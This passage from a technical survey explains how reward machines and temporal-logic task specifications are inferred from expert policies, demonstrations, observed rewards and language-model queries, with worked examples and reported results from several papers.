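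If rewards could be anything, every choice of V would give a solution. Cao and colleagues measured this ambiguity, and restricting rewards to the machine's form removes most of it. The patrol machine has 16 unknown rewards, one for each combination of node and label. There is also an unknown value of V for each of the 48 reachable pairs of cell and node (the agent can't be in a room and still need that room). This gives 64 unknowns and 48 × 4 = 192 equations. Some freedom always remains, since adding the same number to all 16 rewards doesn't change the policy.

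A system with more equations than unknowns may have no solution. Shehab and colleagues note that some policies are not optimal for any reward of the required form. A solution exists when the expert fits the model exactly, but there may be none for real data.

### How much history is enough

A finite prefix tree policy could in principle be misleading. The expert might behave the same way after two histories of up to 100 labels and only then reveal a difference. Shehab and colleagues prove that this can't go on forever. If the true machine has at most u nodes and the environment has |S| states, a depth of

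l* = |S| × u²

is sufficient, and the learned machine is then policy-equivalent to the true one. For the patrol task, l* is 16 × 4² = 256.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learned machine satisfies every constraint from histories of up to l* labels but violates one from a longer pair of histories, σ and σ′. The machine then sends both histories to the same node, even though the expert chooses differently after them in some state s.

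We run the true machine and the learned machine together along σ and record the environment state and each machine's node at every step. There are at most |S| × u × u = l* such triples, so a history longer than l* must repeat one. We cut out everything between the two occurrences. The shortened history is still possible in the environment, because it continues from the same state, and it ends in the same triple as before. We repeat this until no more than l* labels are left, and do the same with σ′.

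Each shortened history still ends in s and reaches the same true node as its original, so the expert still chooses differently after the two. Each also reaches the same learned node as its original, so the learned machine still sends both to one node. But this pair is short enough to be among the original constraints, which the learned machine was supposed to satisfy.

In practice, a learner can often stop much earlier. The true machine satisfies every constraint, so it is among the solutions if the node limit is high enough. If the solver lists all the solutions and they differ only in the names of their nodes, the learner has found the true machine and needs no more history.

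The patrol task shows how quickly this can happen. Four nodes and four labels allow 4¹⁶ transition structures, or about 4.3 billion. For each label, non-stuttering allows only 41 of the 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign next nodes, which leaves 41⁴, or about 2.8 million structures. A prefix tree policy of depth 6 then cuts these to six. All six are the true machine, and they differ only in which of the 3! = 6 possible numberings they give the three nodes other than the starting one.

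The learner also recovers the machine without assuming non-stuttering, but it needs 168,341 pairs of histories instead of 7,264. Solving takes 7.0 seconds instead of 0.8, and writing the constraints into the solver takes far longer as well.

The table compares the four tasks. In the stacking tasks, a robot rearranges three coloured blocks on three piles, which gives 60 configurations. "Stack" requires the robot to reach three particular configurations in order, and the next part covers "stack-avoid".

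| Task | States | Node limit | Sufficient depth | Depth used | Machines left, up to renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 1 |
| Patrol with hallways | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 1 |
| Stack | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 1 |
| Stack-avoid | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | 1, smaller than the true machine |
| Stack-avoid | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | Many (over 1,000 solutions, counting renamings) |

The hallway version has fewer states than the plain patrol, so its sufficient depth is lower, but the learner used a greater depth because the agent has to cross a hallway cell between rooms. This lengthens the shortest history that reaches the last node from A, B, C to A, H, B, H, C. The formula is therefore a poor guide to which tasks are hard in practice. The depths it gives are also far too large for a program that lists histories, because the number of histories grows exponentially with depth. *Active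 Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* extends the method to unknown labels and has the same sufficient depth, but using the full policy there was practically infeasible beyond depth 10.

### When success and failure look the same

In stack-avoid, the robot must stack the blocks in configuration a and then in configuration b, without passing through a forbidden configuration d. All other configurations have the label I, for "intermediate". The true machine has four nodes, which we can call Start, Ready (after a), Success and Failure. Success gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Passing through d gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and leads to Failure, which gives no further reward.

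The robot can't leave Success or Failure, and its choice of action doesn't affect its reward in either, so the entropy bonus makes it best to choose uniformly at random in both. After the sequences (a, I, b) and (a, I, d, b), the robot is in the same configuration and behaves identically, although it has succeeded in one case and failed in the other.

With a limit of three nodes, the solver found one machine up to renaming, which is smaller than the true one. With a limit of four, it found more than 1,000 solutions. Shehab and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity in the specification in the first version of their paper, but to insufficient depth in the revised version.

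No depth is enough to separate Success from Failure, because once the robot reaches either node, it stays there and acts at random whatever labels follow. The machine that merges the two nodes into a single End node therefore satisfies every constraint that the robot's behaviour could generate.

A limit of four nodes leaves so many solutions because the merged machine needs only three, which leaves the fourth almost unconstrained. It may be unreachable, or it may duplicate one of the other three. The following table counts the possibilities, assuming non-stuttering and that irrelevant labels leave Start and Ready unchanged. The total depends on whether d is harmless before the robot has reached a.

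| Role of the fourth node | d harmless before a | d ends the task before a |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 648 | 432 |
| Copy of End | 336 | 552 |
| Copy of Start | 114 | 30 |
| Copy of Ready | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 1,110 | 1,026 |

The first entry is the easiest to check. From an unreachable node, label a can lead back to the same node, to Ready or to End. It can't lead to Start, because another a would then move the machine to Ready, which would break non-stuttering. Likewise, b has three options, d has three and I has four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations. There are six ways to number the nodes other than Start, giving 648. The true machine is in the second row, as one of the many ways to split End in two.

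All of these machines satisfy the constraints at every depth, so even an infinitely deep policy would leave more than 1,000 solutions. A deeper policy could only remove solutions outside this set, and we can't tell how many there were because the paper gives no exact total. The first version's explanation is closer to the truth, although the specification is clear about which outcome is better. The ambiguity arises because the expert behaves the same way after either outcome and because the node limit allows a spare node.

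The merged machine can still represent the robot's preference for success, because its rewards depend on the label as well as the node. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 at the moment of success. If the merged machine gives a reward of 10 for the transition from Ready to End on label b, 0.2 for the transition on label d, and nothing afterwards, every choice before End has the same value as under the true machine, and the robot behaves identically. The two rewards must differ, or the robot would be as willing to enter d as b.

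The merged machine's nodes no longer record the outcome. Someone who inspects only the transition diagram sees that b and d both finish the task. A program that starts the next task when the machine reaches Success, or raises an alarm when it reaches Failure, would have no node to refer to. The single reward of 10 is also specific to the original discount factor. If γ rises to 0.99, success under the true machine is worth 100, but the merged machine still gives 10.

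### From a full policy to demonstrations

An expert's exact action probabilities are not normally known. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of the work, extends the method to a finite set of demonstrations. The learner estimates each probability by counting how often the expert took an action in a given state after a given label history.

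Probabilities estimated from samples almost always differ slightly, so the learner has to decide which differences are real. If it misses a real difference, it keeps machines it should have ruled out, and if it accepts a false one, it may rule out the true machine.

Shehab and colleagues used the two stacking tasks to test the effect of sample size, with simulated runs of 20 steps. The table gives the number of solutions the solver found. The best possible result is 2, because a single three-node machine counts once for each way of numbering its two later nodes.

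| Demonstrations | Stack | Stack-avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 40 |
| 200 | – | 8 |
| 500 | – | 8 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 12 | – |
| 5,000 | 4 | – |
| 10,000 | 4 | – |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

Early demonstrations rule out most candidate machines, but removing the last ambiguity takes many more. In the stack task, 5,000 demonstrations left only the true machine and one alternative, which differs in a single transition. The alternative goes back a stage if the robot returns to a after reaching b. Excluding it took between 100,000 and a million demonstrations.

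In stack-avoid, a million demonstrations were not enough to rule out one alternative machine. That machine stays in Ready when the robot passes through d, so passing through this forbidden configuration has no effect on the rest of the task. Two short histories, (a, I, a) and (a, I, d, I, a), would rule it out, because the robot should act purposefully after the first and at random after the second. Runs of 20 steps are long enough to contain both, so the problem here is too little data. The second history is rare because, after d, the robot wanders at random among 60 configurations and rarely comes back to a.

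The method worked less well on a simulated robot arm that had to visit three poses. Shehab and colleagues trained a neural network as the expert, using reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. They divided the arm's joint angles and speeds into small ranges, which gave about 17.4 million states, and allowed 25 combinations of torques as actions. Given 1 million trajectories, the solver found no machine that satisfied all the constraints. After they relaxed the constraints, it found two, up to renaming.

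This result is much weaker than the ones on the grids. A trained network only approximates an optimal policy, and a single false difference between histories can make the problem unsolvable. The data are also sparse. Training runs lasted 160 steps, and a million runs of that length would visit each state about nine times on average, before the learner separates those visits by label history. The theorem is of little practical help either, because with a limit of three nodes the sufficient depth would be about 157 million labels.

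The last experiment used 200 trajectories of real mice moving through a labyrinth. There is no true reward machine to compare with the learned one, so Shehab and colleagues measured the distance between the policy the learned machine induces and the policy estimated from the mice's trajectories. The distance was 2.66, about 10% lower than the 2.97 for a policy that chooses uniformly at random.

The mice had visited only a small part of the state space, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. The reward equations use the logarithm of each probability, which is not finite at zero, so the researchers raised every probability to at least 0.05. For most actions, the calculation therefore used a value they had chosen instead of data from the mice. Allowing a third node didn't help, and one of the resulting machines had a distance of 2.71, slightly worse than the smaller machine's.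 An extra node cannot worsen the best available fit, but the solver only looks for machines that satisfy the constraints and does not rank them by how closely they match the behaviour.

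## How are specifications inferred from a few demonstrations?

A person teaching a robot usually gives it a few successful runs, not the exact action probabilities that Shehab and colleagues' learner had. Every run satisfies the formula "true", so "true" fits any set of demonstrations. The specification that accepts exactly the demonstrated runs also fits them. The intended task lies between these extremes, and checking which specifications fit the demonstrations isn't enough to identify it.

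Failed runs would rule out the trivial specification "true", which every run satisfies, but they are hard to collect. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) notes that asking a demonstrator to spill a drink or crash into an obstacle can be unsafe. A learner that sees only successes therefore needs another way to choose among the specifications that fit them.

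### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

A few demonstrations can be enough to infer a specification, partly because people rarely succeed at a hard task by accident. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) compares how often the demonstrator satisfies a specification with how often an agent acting at random would.

Let q be the chance rate, the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy the specification φ in a run of fixed length. Let p be the demonstrator's own success rate. Many distributions over runs have a success rate of p, and the principle of maximum entropy picks the one that assumes the least beyond that. It has the form

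Pr(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) × exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z,

where r(ξ) is the probability of the run ξ under random actions, φ(ξ) is 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 otherwise, and λ and Z are constants that make the probabilities come out right. Since φ(ξ) has only two possible values, the formula multiplies all satisfying runs by one number and all other runs by another. The satisfying runs have a total probability of q under random actions and need a total of p, so their multiplier is p/q. For the other runs it is (1 − p)/(1 − q).

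The factor r(ξ) is the same for every specification, so it cancels when the learner compares candidates. If k of n demonstrations satisfy φ, what remains is the weight

(p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The learner doesn't know p, so it uses the observed rate k/n. When every demonstration succeeds, the weight is simply (1/q)ⁿ.

The table applies this to three candidates with made-up chance rates. All the demonstrations satisfy all three candidates, which start out equally probable.

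| Candidate | Chance rate | Weight after one demonstration | Weight after two | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Reach the office | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.8% |
| Coffee, then office | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 95.2% |

The weights also allow for mistakes, so a stricter task can outweigh a looser one even if a demonstration fails it. Suppose that nine out of ten demonstrations satisfy "coffee, then office" and all ten satisfy "reach the office". The first task has a weight of 9⁹ × (1/9) = 9⁸, or about 43 million, and the second has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

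The formula has an unwanted symmetry. An easy specification that the demonstrator almost never satisfies gets the same weight as a hard one that the demonstrator almost always satisfies. "Never deliver coffee" has a chance rate of 0.9 here, and if only one of the ten demonstrations satisfied it, its weight would also be 9⁸. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance.

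### Why the class still has to be limited

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if the same demonstrations satisfy two specifications and one is narrower, the narrower one has at least as much weight. This speeds up their search because the program can skip a candidate once it has found a narrower one that fits the same demonstrations.

If the class of specifications is unlimited, the same result favors memorizing the demonstrations. Suppose there are two different demonstrations of four moves each, on a deterministic grid with four possible moves. An agent acting at random reproduces one or the other with probability 2/4⁴ = 1/128. The specification "exactly these two runs" then has a weight of 128² = 16,384, and would receive 99.4% of the probability if added to the table as a fourth candidate.

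A learner can exclude such specifications from its class or give long ones a lower prior probability. If each extra symbol halves a specification's prior probability, eight extra symbols are enough to rank the memorized runs below "coffee, then office", at 16,384/2⁸ = 64 against 100. A list of runs also gets longer with each new demonstration, while the description of the task stays the same length.

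In an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot moves on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. It already has the task of recharging while avoiding lava, and five demonstrations are meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The experiment uses a limited class of specifications, each of which adds one of 930 short formulas to the known task. Some of these formulas are odd, such as a rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava.

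The search took about 95 seconds and found the intended rule, that after touching water the robot must visit a drying tile before it recharges. It computed chance rates for only 172 of the candidates. Computing these rates is the slow step and is intractable in general, but each calculation took 0.4 seconds on average.

### Turning demonstrations into labelled examples

The 2017 method needs a list of candidate specifications in advance. It also treats chance outcomes as if the demonstrator controlled them. If p = 1, the formula gives zero probability to every run in which wind blows the robot into the lava, even if the robot could not have prevented it.

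*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems. It models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, like Shehab and colleagues' expert, with a reward only for success. Such a demonstrator chooses each action without knowing the random outcomes that will follow. The paper also replaces the fixed list of candidates with a search through all finite automata over the tile colours.

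The search invents labelled examples. Programs that find small automata consistent with labelled successes and failures already existed, so the remaining problem was to decide which runs to label as failures when the demonstrator never shows any. The method repeats these steps:

1. Choose an automaton that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. There are none at first. The program lists the 20 smallest automata that agree and picks one at random, favouring small ones.
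2. Work out how an agent pursuing that task would act, and calculate the surprise of the demonstrations, which is minus the logarithm of their probability.
3. Look for a point where a run could have departed from a demonstration, and where making the alternatives more or less valuable would reduce the surprise.
4. Generate a run that departs at that point and reverse the automaton's verdict on it. If the automaton accepts the run, label it a failure. If the automaton rejects it, label it a success.
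5. Go back to step 1 with the new example included.

The program scores each automaton by adding its description length to the surprise, and lower scores are better. It sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the better sets of examples it has found.

In one demonstration in the grid with lava and water, the robot slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then heads for the charger. If the first automaton requires only recharging and avoiding lava, this detour is surprising, because the robot could have gone directly from the water to the charger. The program therefore labels the direct route a failure, and the next automaton has to reject it. The simplest way to do so may be to require drying.

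In a simplified example, the robot has 20 possible runs from the water. All of them avoid lava and reach the charger, but only the demonstrated run visits a drying tile first. Under the first automaton, each run has a probability of 1/20, so the demonstrated run has a surprise of ln 20 ≈ 3.0. With the demonstrator's reliability set to 10, as in the experiments, an automaton that rejects the other 19 runs raises the demonstrated run's probability to e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 19), or 99.9%, and its surprise falls almost to zero. The new automaton therefore scores better if its description is less than about 3 units longer.

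In one experiment, the program had a single unfinished demonstration and considered only automata that required recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In a harder version, it had two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task. It again learned the drying rule, and by round 15 it had also learned that nothing can make up for entering lava. The first search took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for listing automata in order of size. The second took 542 seconds, compared with 617.

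The results depended partly on two simplifications, ignoring blank tiles and merging repeated colours into one, much like the non-stuttering condition in Shehab and colleagues' work. The learned automata also differed from the true one on some sequences that this grid made indistinguishable within the planning limit of 15 steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a more general limit: if a task requires avoiding a kind of tile that the demonstration area doesn't contain, no analysis of the demonstrations can reveal that requirement.

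### Learning from formula templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, limit the class by fixing the general form of a task. Each formula joins three kinds of clause with "and":

- A condition always holds, such as G ¬collision.
- The agent eventually completes a subtask, such as F plate.
- One subtask waits for another, such as ¬bowl U plate, meaning that the bowl is not in place before the plate is.

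Clauses about a subtask apply only in runs where that subtask is relevant. The designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function, and lists of possible conditions and subtasks. The learner only decides which clauses belong in the formula. One test had five threats to avoid and four places to visit in a fixed order, which gives 2⁵ × 2⁴ × 4! = 12,288 possible formulas.

Shah and colleagues compare three prior distributions over the ordering clauses. The first puts all the subtasks in a single chain. The second allows several chains, with no ordering between them. The third allows branching, so one subtask can come before several others that have no fixed order among themselves. A sampling program estimates the probability of each formula given the demonstrations.

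Their likelihood requires no model of the environment. Each additional clause doubles the likelihood of any demonstration that satisfies the whole formula, and a demonstration that violates the formula has a very low likelihood. This amounts to assuming that a demonstration would satisfy each clause by chance with probability one half, independently of the others. They also tried a likelihood that treated all satisfied formulas alike, but it favoured simple, uninformative formulas.

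Assuming independence exaggerates the evidence for long orderings. A chain of four subtasks contains six pairwise clauses, so it multiplies the likelihood of each demonstration by 2⁶ = 64. An agent that visited the four places in random order would get the order right once in 24 tries, so a factor based on chance would be 24. For eight subtasks, the factor is about 268 million under independence and 40,320 based on chance.

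In two simulated tasks with five places to visit, ten demonstrations were enough to place the true formula among the five most probable under both priors tested. The choice of prior mattered more when four places had a fixed order. The prior with separate chains eventually recovered the exact formula, but the prior with branching had not done so after 30 demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues also had six people set a dinner table with up to eight items, and recorded 71 demonstrations in total. The true rules were to keep clear of the centrepiece, place every item needed for the meal, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was always among the top five. With the branching prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations had an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon.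 The participants happened to do this in all but four demonstrations. A robot following the extra rule would still set the table correctly, but it might wait unnecessarily for a fork.

Including failed examples did not remove this problem. In a test with 24 simulated air-combat missions, an expert judged whether each mission had met its objectives, one of which was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula correctly limited friendly losses, but it also required shooting down three quarters of the enemy fighters. According to Shah and colleagues, it included this unnecessary clause because the two outcomes often occurred together. The formulas still predicted the expert's judgements better than recurrent neural networks did, but the networks were a weak comparison because they tended to predict the most common outcome every time.

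### Excluding formulas with cheaper runs

Chou and colleagues get more information from each demonstration by assuming that the demonstrator keeps some cost, such as path length, low. The demonstration satisfies the true formula at no more than 1 + δ times the lowest possible cost, and the learner knows δ. Any run whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then violate the true formula, since otherwise the demonstration would exceed that bound.

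This turns the informal argument about the coffee run at the start into a general procedure. The agent took four moves to fetch the coffee and reach the office, but could have reached the office in two. If δ = 0.7, every run shorter than 4/1.7 ≈ 2.4 moves must be a failure. The two-move run satisfies "reach the office", so that formula is wrong. If δ = 1, the limit is exactly two moves, so the two-move run doesn't have to be a failure and "reach the office" is not ruled out.

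The program starts with the smallest formulas and proposes one that fits the demonstrations. It then looks for a run that satisfies this formula at lower cost than the demonstrations. If it finds one, it adds that run as an example that later formulas must reject, and proposes another formula. When no formula of the current size fits, it allows a larger one. Chou and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a shortest consistent formula if the class contains the true one and the planner always finds a lower-cost run when one exists. Their planner for complex robots doesn't meet the second condition, though it worked well in their tests.

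They also prove that assuming a more nearly optimal demonstrator can only shrink the set of consistent formulas. Even optimal behaviour can leave several, as in a task where a robot must visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. In one floor plan, the most efficient route already passed the coffee machine before the goal, so the learner did not infer that the order was required. In a second demonstration, on a different floor plan, the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal. The learner found a more efficient route without this detour, so it rejected the formula that allowed any order and recovered the full task.

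In a harder test, a robot arm with seven joints had to press a tap button, grasp a cup and deliver it without tilting it too far. Two human demonstrations in virtual reality were enough to infer the specification, with δ = 0.7. The first formula was too loose about the order of the steps and the angle of the cup, the second corrected the angle, and the third was the true formula. Each round took 30 minutes.

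Chou and colleagues also taught a simulated quadrotor to inspect three regions around a building without hitting it. Here the learner had to infer the regions' boundaries and the demonstrator's cost function as well as the formula. After one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the regions to visit. With two demonstrations it inferred the right formula, and with four it also inferred the exact cost function.

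### What the methods assume about the demonstrator

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrator | Other knowledge required | Why "true" loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rates, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Succeeds at least as often as random actions would | A list of candidates and the environment's dynamics | Random actions always satisfy it |
| Specification search, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Favours actions that make success more likely | The environment's dynamics | It makes purposeful actions surprising |
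| Templates, by Shah and colleagues | Satisfies the formula in nearly every run | Lists of possible conditions and subtasks | It has no clauses |
| Cheaper runs, by Chou and colleagues | Comes within a known factor of the lowest cost | The dynamics and the form of the cost function | Cheaper runs satisfy it |

These assumptions lead to different conclusions from the same behaviour. Both demonstrations with the robot arm passed through a region irrelevant to the task. The learned formula left the region out, because passing through it added no cost and so needed no explanation. A learner based on chance rates would have preferred a formula that required visiting the region, if its class of formulas contained one, because random movements would often miss it.

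If someone takes an unnecessary detour to avoid a colleague, the assumption that demonstrations are efficient makes the detour look like part of the task. Shah and colleagues' method ignores the route's length and would add a clause to the specification only if the detour matched one of the listed conditions or subtasks.

### Building the automaton first

A learner can find an automaton's nodes first and the rewards afterwards, instead of searching for the whole objective at once. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) choose an automaton that helps predict the next label in the demonstrations. For each pair of node and current label, they collect all the labels that come next. They look for a small automaton that keeps these sets small, by minimizing the sum of the logarithms of their sizes over all steps.

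In the coffee task, an expert in an empty cell may next be in another empty cell, at the coffee machine or at the office. Without memory, these three possible labels give a penalty of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per step. If the node records whether the expert has the coffee, only two labels are possible in each node, and the penalty falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The lower penalty favors creating the two nodes that the task needs, before rewards are considered. The program then uses ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to assign a reward to each combination of node and label.

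This method learned all four history-dependent tasks in the office grid: delivering coffee, mail or both, and patrolling four locations. Two standard inverse reinforcement learning methods, which had no record of past events, failed on all four, so the comparison is mostly evidence that memory is necessary. With 16 demonstrations on a simulated two-jointed arm, the new method learned three of four tasks. It did worse than the comparison methods on the fourth, whose true automaton has seven nodes. Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search settled on the wrong structure. They also list as a limitation that the method needs a correct, hand-specified labelling function.

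Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, avoid the search. Their program clusters the positions where objects often come to rest and treats each cluster as a subgoal. Each node of the automaton represents a set of completed subgoals. The program adds the transitions used in each demonstration and converts their frequencies into probabilities that represent the demonstrators' preferences.

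The program learned an automaton with six valid orders for placing the blocks from nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks. When a robot following the most common order couldn't find the yellow block, it switched to another valid order. In Baert and colleagues' comparison, a program that searched for automata with a satisfiability solver ran out of time on tasks with more than three subgoals. A method for learning LTL formulas from successful examples didn't find the right formula even for simple tasks.

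The program is fast because it is heavily restricted. It records each subgoal only once per demonstration, so it can't learn a patrol that returns to the same place, and it can't represent something the robot must avoid. It generalizes by merging histories that complete the same subgoals. If one demonstration places blocks in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order B, A, D, C, the automaton also accepts A, B, D, C, because both demonstrations pass through the node for "A and B done".

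The program accepts only transitions that appear in the demonstrations. If four blocks can be placed in any order, there are 12 possible transitions from one placed block to two, and each demonstration includes just one of them. The program therefore needs at least 12 demonstrations before it accepts all 24 orders. Shah and colleagues' templates allow any order by leaving out the ordering clauses.

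### Recent work on language and damaged traces

A verbal description and a set of demonstrations can each supply what the other leaves out. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combines a large language model with the specification search from 2021. In its main example, a person tells the robot to avoid lava and recharge, but forgets to mention drying off. The demonstrations imply the missing rule. Neither source alone was enough to identify the correct automaton consistently, but they complemented each other.

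The researchers' program finds two small automata that fit the examples so far and picks a sequence of tiles that one accepts and the other rejects. It asks the language model whether that sequence is acceptable, and the answer becomes a new labelled example. The final automaton is therefore guaranteed to agree with the examples, though the language model may have labelled some of them incorrectly. When the researchers asked the language model to write the automaton itself, the result had a seemingly random structure.

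The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Without "unsure", it often reasoned that the answer was unclear and then made one up, which gave the automaton rules that neither the description nor the examples supported. When the model answers "unsure", for example about whether the robot may recharge straight after touching water, the program skips the question and relies on the demonstrations instead. Allowing "unsure", adding a task description and letting the program ask more questions each improved performance. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) also uses questions that separate competing specifications.

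*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for up to k wrong entries in each recorded trace, where an entry records whether one proposition held at one step. The learner looks for the smallest formula that, for each recorded trace, gives the right verdict on at least one trace that differs from it in at most k entries. It can also tolerate a set share of recorded traces for which this fails.

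In their tests, the learned formulas were closer to the true ones than those from an existing method that assumes correct traces. Allowing for errors makes each trace less informative, though. With the office grid's eight propositions, the five-step coffee trace has 40 entries, so there are 41 possible true traces if k = 1 and 821 if k = 2. The method also needs failed examples, because a formula that is always true would fit any set of successful ones.

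Many robot systems now skip demonstrations and translate a spoken or written instruction into temporal logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) attributes the approach's recent popularity to advances in language models, and reports that some of the work includes guarantees about the translation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that also matches the places and objects in the instruction to the robot's surroundings. Its plans are correct relative to the translated formula, the grounding of the formula's symbols and the model of the robot's actions. If the person forgets to say that the robot must dry off before recharging, a perfect translation will omit that requirement too, and a plan that recharges a wet robot will still count as correct.

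## What do observed rewards, preferences and questions to a teacher add?

Demonstrations show what an expert does but not what reward the expert gets. In Shehab and colleagues' stacking task, the true and merged machines produce the same behaviour, but an observer who also saw the rewards could tell them apart, because the merged machine gives its whole reward at the moment of success.

Different kinds of evidence rule out different machines. Suppose the true machine gives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then reaching the office, and γ = 0.9. Consider three alternatives:

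- Double gives 2 for the delivery instead of 1.
- Early gives 0.9 for picking up the coffee, −0.1 for each further step on the way, and 0 for the delivery. This is potential-based shaping with a potential of 1 for the Carrying node, so the best policy stays the same.
- Combined also gives 1 for entering a cell that is both a coffee machine and the office. The office grid has no such cell.

| Evidence | Excludes Double? | Excludes Early? | Excludes Combined? |
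|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | No | No | No |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | Yes | No | No |
| The rewards an agent receives in the grid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which of two label sequences ends with the higher reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| The exact reward at the end of any label sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two machines are input-output equivalent if they give the same rewards for every label sequence. This is stricter than policy equivalence, so a learner that must match every reward will reject Early, even though an agent trained on Early would deliver the coffee just as well.

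### Fitting a machine to observed rewards

An agent that learns by trial and error receives rewards anyway, so it can infer the machine while it practises. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a loop:

1. Hold a hypothesis, which is a reward machine that fits all the stored runs.
2. Act in the environment, using the hypothesis's current node as memory, and record the labels and rewards.
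3. If the hypothesis predicts a wrong reward at any step, store the run as a counterexample.
4. Find a smallest machine that fits all the stored runs, and return to step 2.

In the coffee task, the first hypothesis might be a one-node machine that never gives a reward. The agent eventually wanders past the coffee machine to the office and receives a reward of 1. The smallest machine that fits this run still has one node and gives 1 for any visit to the office. The agent then walks straight to the office and receives 0, so no one-node machine fits both runs.

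A two-node machine that records whether the agent has picked up coffee does fit. So does one that records whether the number of empty labels so far is odd, because the successful run had three and the failed run had two. If the learner picks the second machine, it will discover the error once the agent bumps into a wall on the way to the office without coffee. The bump adds a third empty label, so the machine predicts a reward that doesn't come.

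Without the preference for small machines, the learner could fit any set of runs by memorizing them. But deciding whether any machine with at most k nodes fits a given set of runs is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues used a quicker program in their experiments. It starts with a machine that memorizes the runs, then merges nodes as long as the result still fits. The program may not find a smallest machine, and their convergence guarantee doesn't cover it.

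With the exact method, the learner is guaranteed to eventually find an optimal policy and a machine that gives the right reward for every label sequence the environment allows. The proof requires runs of at least 2^(|S|+1) × (u + 1) − 1 steps for an environment with |S| states and a true machine with u nodes. For the office grid, with 108 cells and a four-node machine, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps.

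The shortening argument behind Shehab and colleagues' sufficient depth also applies to wrongly predicted rewards, where it gives a much smaller depth. The hypothesis never has more nodes than the true machine, so runs of 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 steps are enough to reveal any error.

Xu and colleagues' agent, trained in runs of 1,000 steps, learned optimal policies for four office tasks within 150,000 steps. Two alternatives that did not infer a machine reached 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps. In another test, a simulated car had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads, but not on priority roads. In a typical run, the learned machine differed from the true one but, like Combined in the coffee example, gave the same rewards as the true machine for every label sequence possible on that map.

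### Learning from success and failure

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar loop with simpler evidence. The agent learns only whether a run has reached the goal, hit a dead end such as a broken decoration, or done neither so far. The automaton must accept goal traces, reject dead-end traces, and neither accept nor reject unfinished ones.

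Observed rewards supply the negative examples that demonstrations usually lack. If an agent visits the office without coffee and the task remains unfinished, that trace rules out "reach the office" as the task. An agent exploring a simulation produces such traces all the time, at no risk to anyone.

When the current automaton misclassifies a trace, a logic-based program searches for another automaton that fits the stored traces, adding a node if none of the current size does. There are finitely many possible automata, and the program never returns to one that a stored trace has ruled out, so it makes finitely many revisions if the true automaton is among them.

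The table shows the average number of traces of each kind that the program needed in the office grid, over 20 runs.

| Task | Goal | Dead end | Unfinished | Total | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Coffee and mail | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 29.0 | 18.9 |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | 1.6 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 163.2 |

Fewer than nine traces were enough for the coffee task partly because the researchers restricted the class of automata. For example, they excluded those with cycles and allowed at most one condition for moving from one node to another.

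Larger tasks were much harder. For a crafting task with five steps in its longest sequence, the search exceeded its two-hour limit in 9 of the 20 runs. *FORM* (2025) also reports that this kind of search quickly becomes infeasible as the number of nodes or propositions grows.

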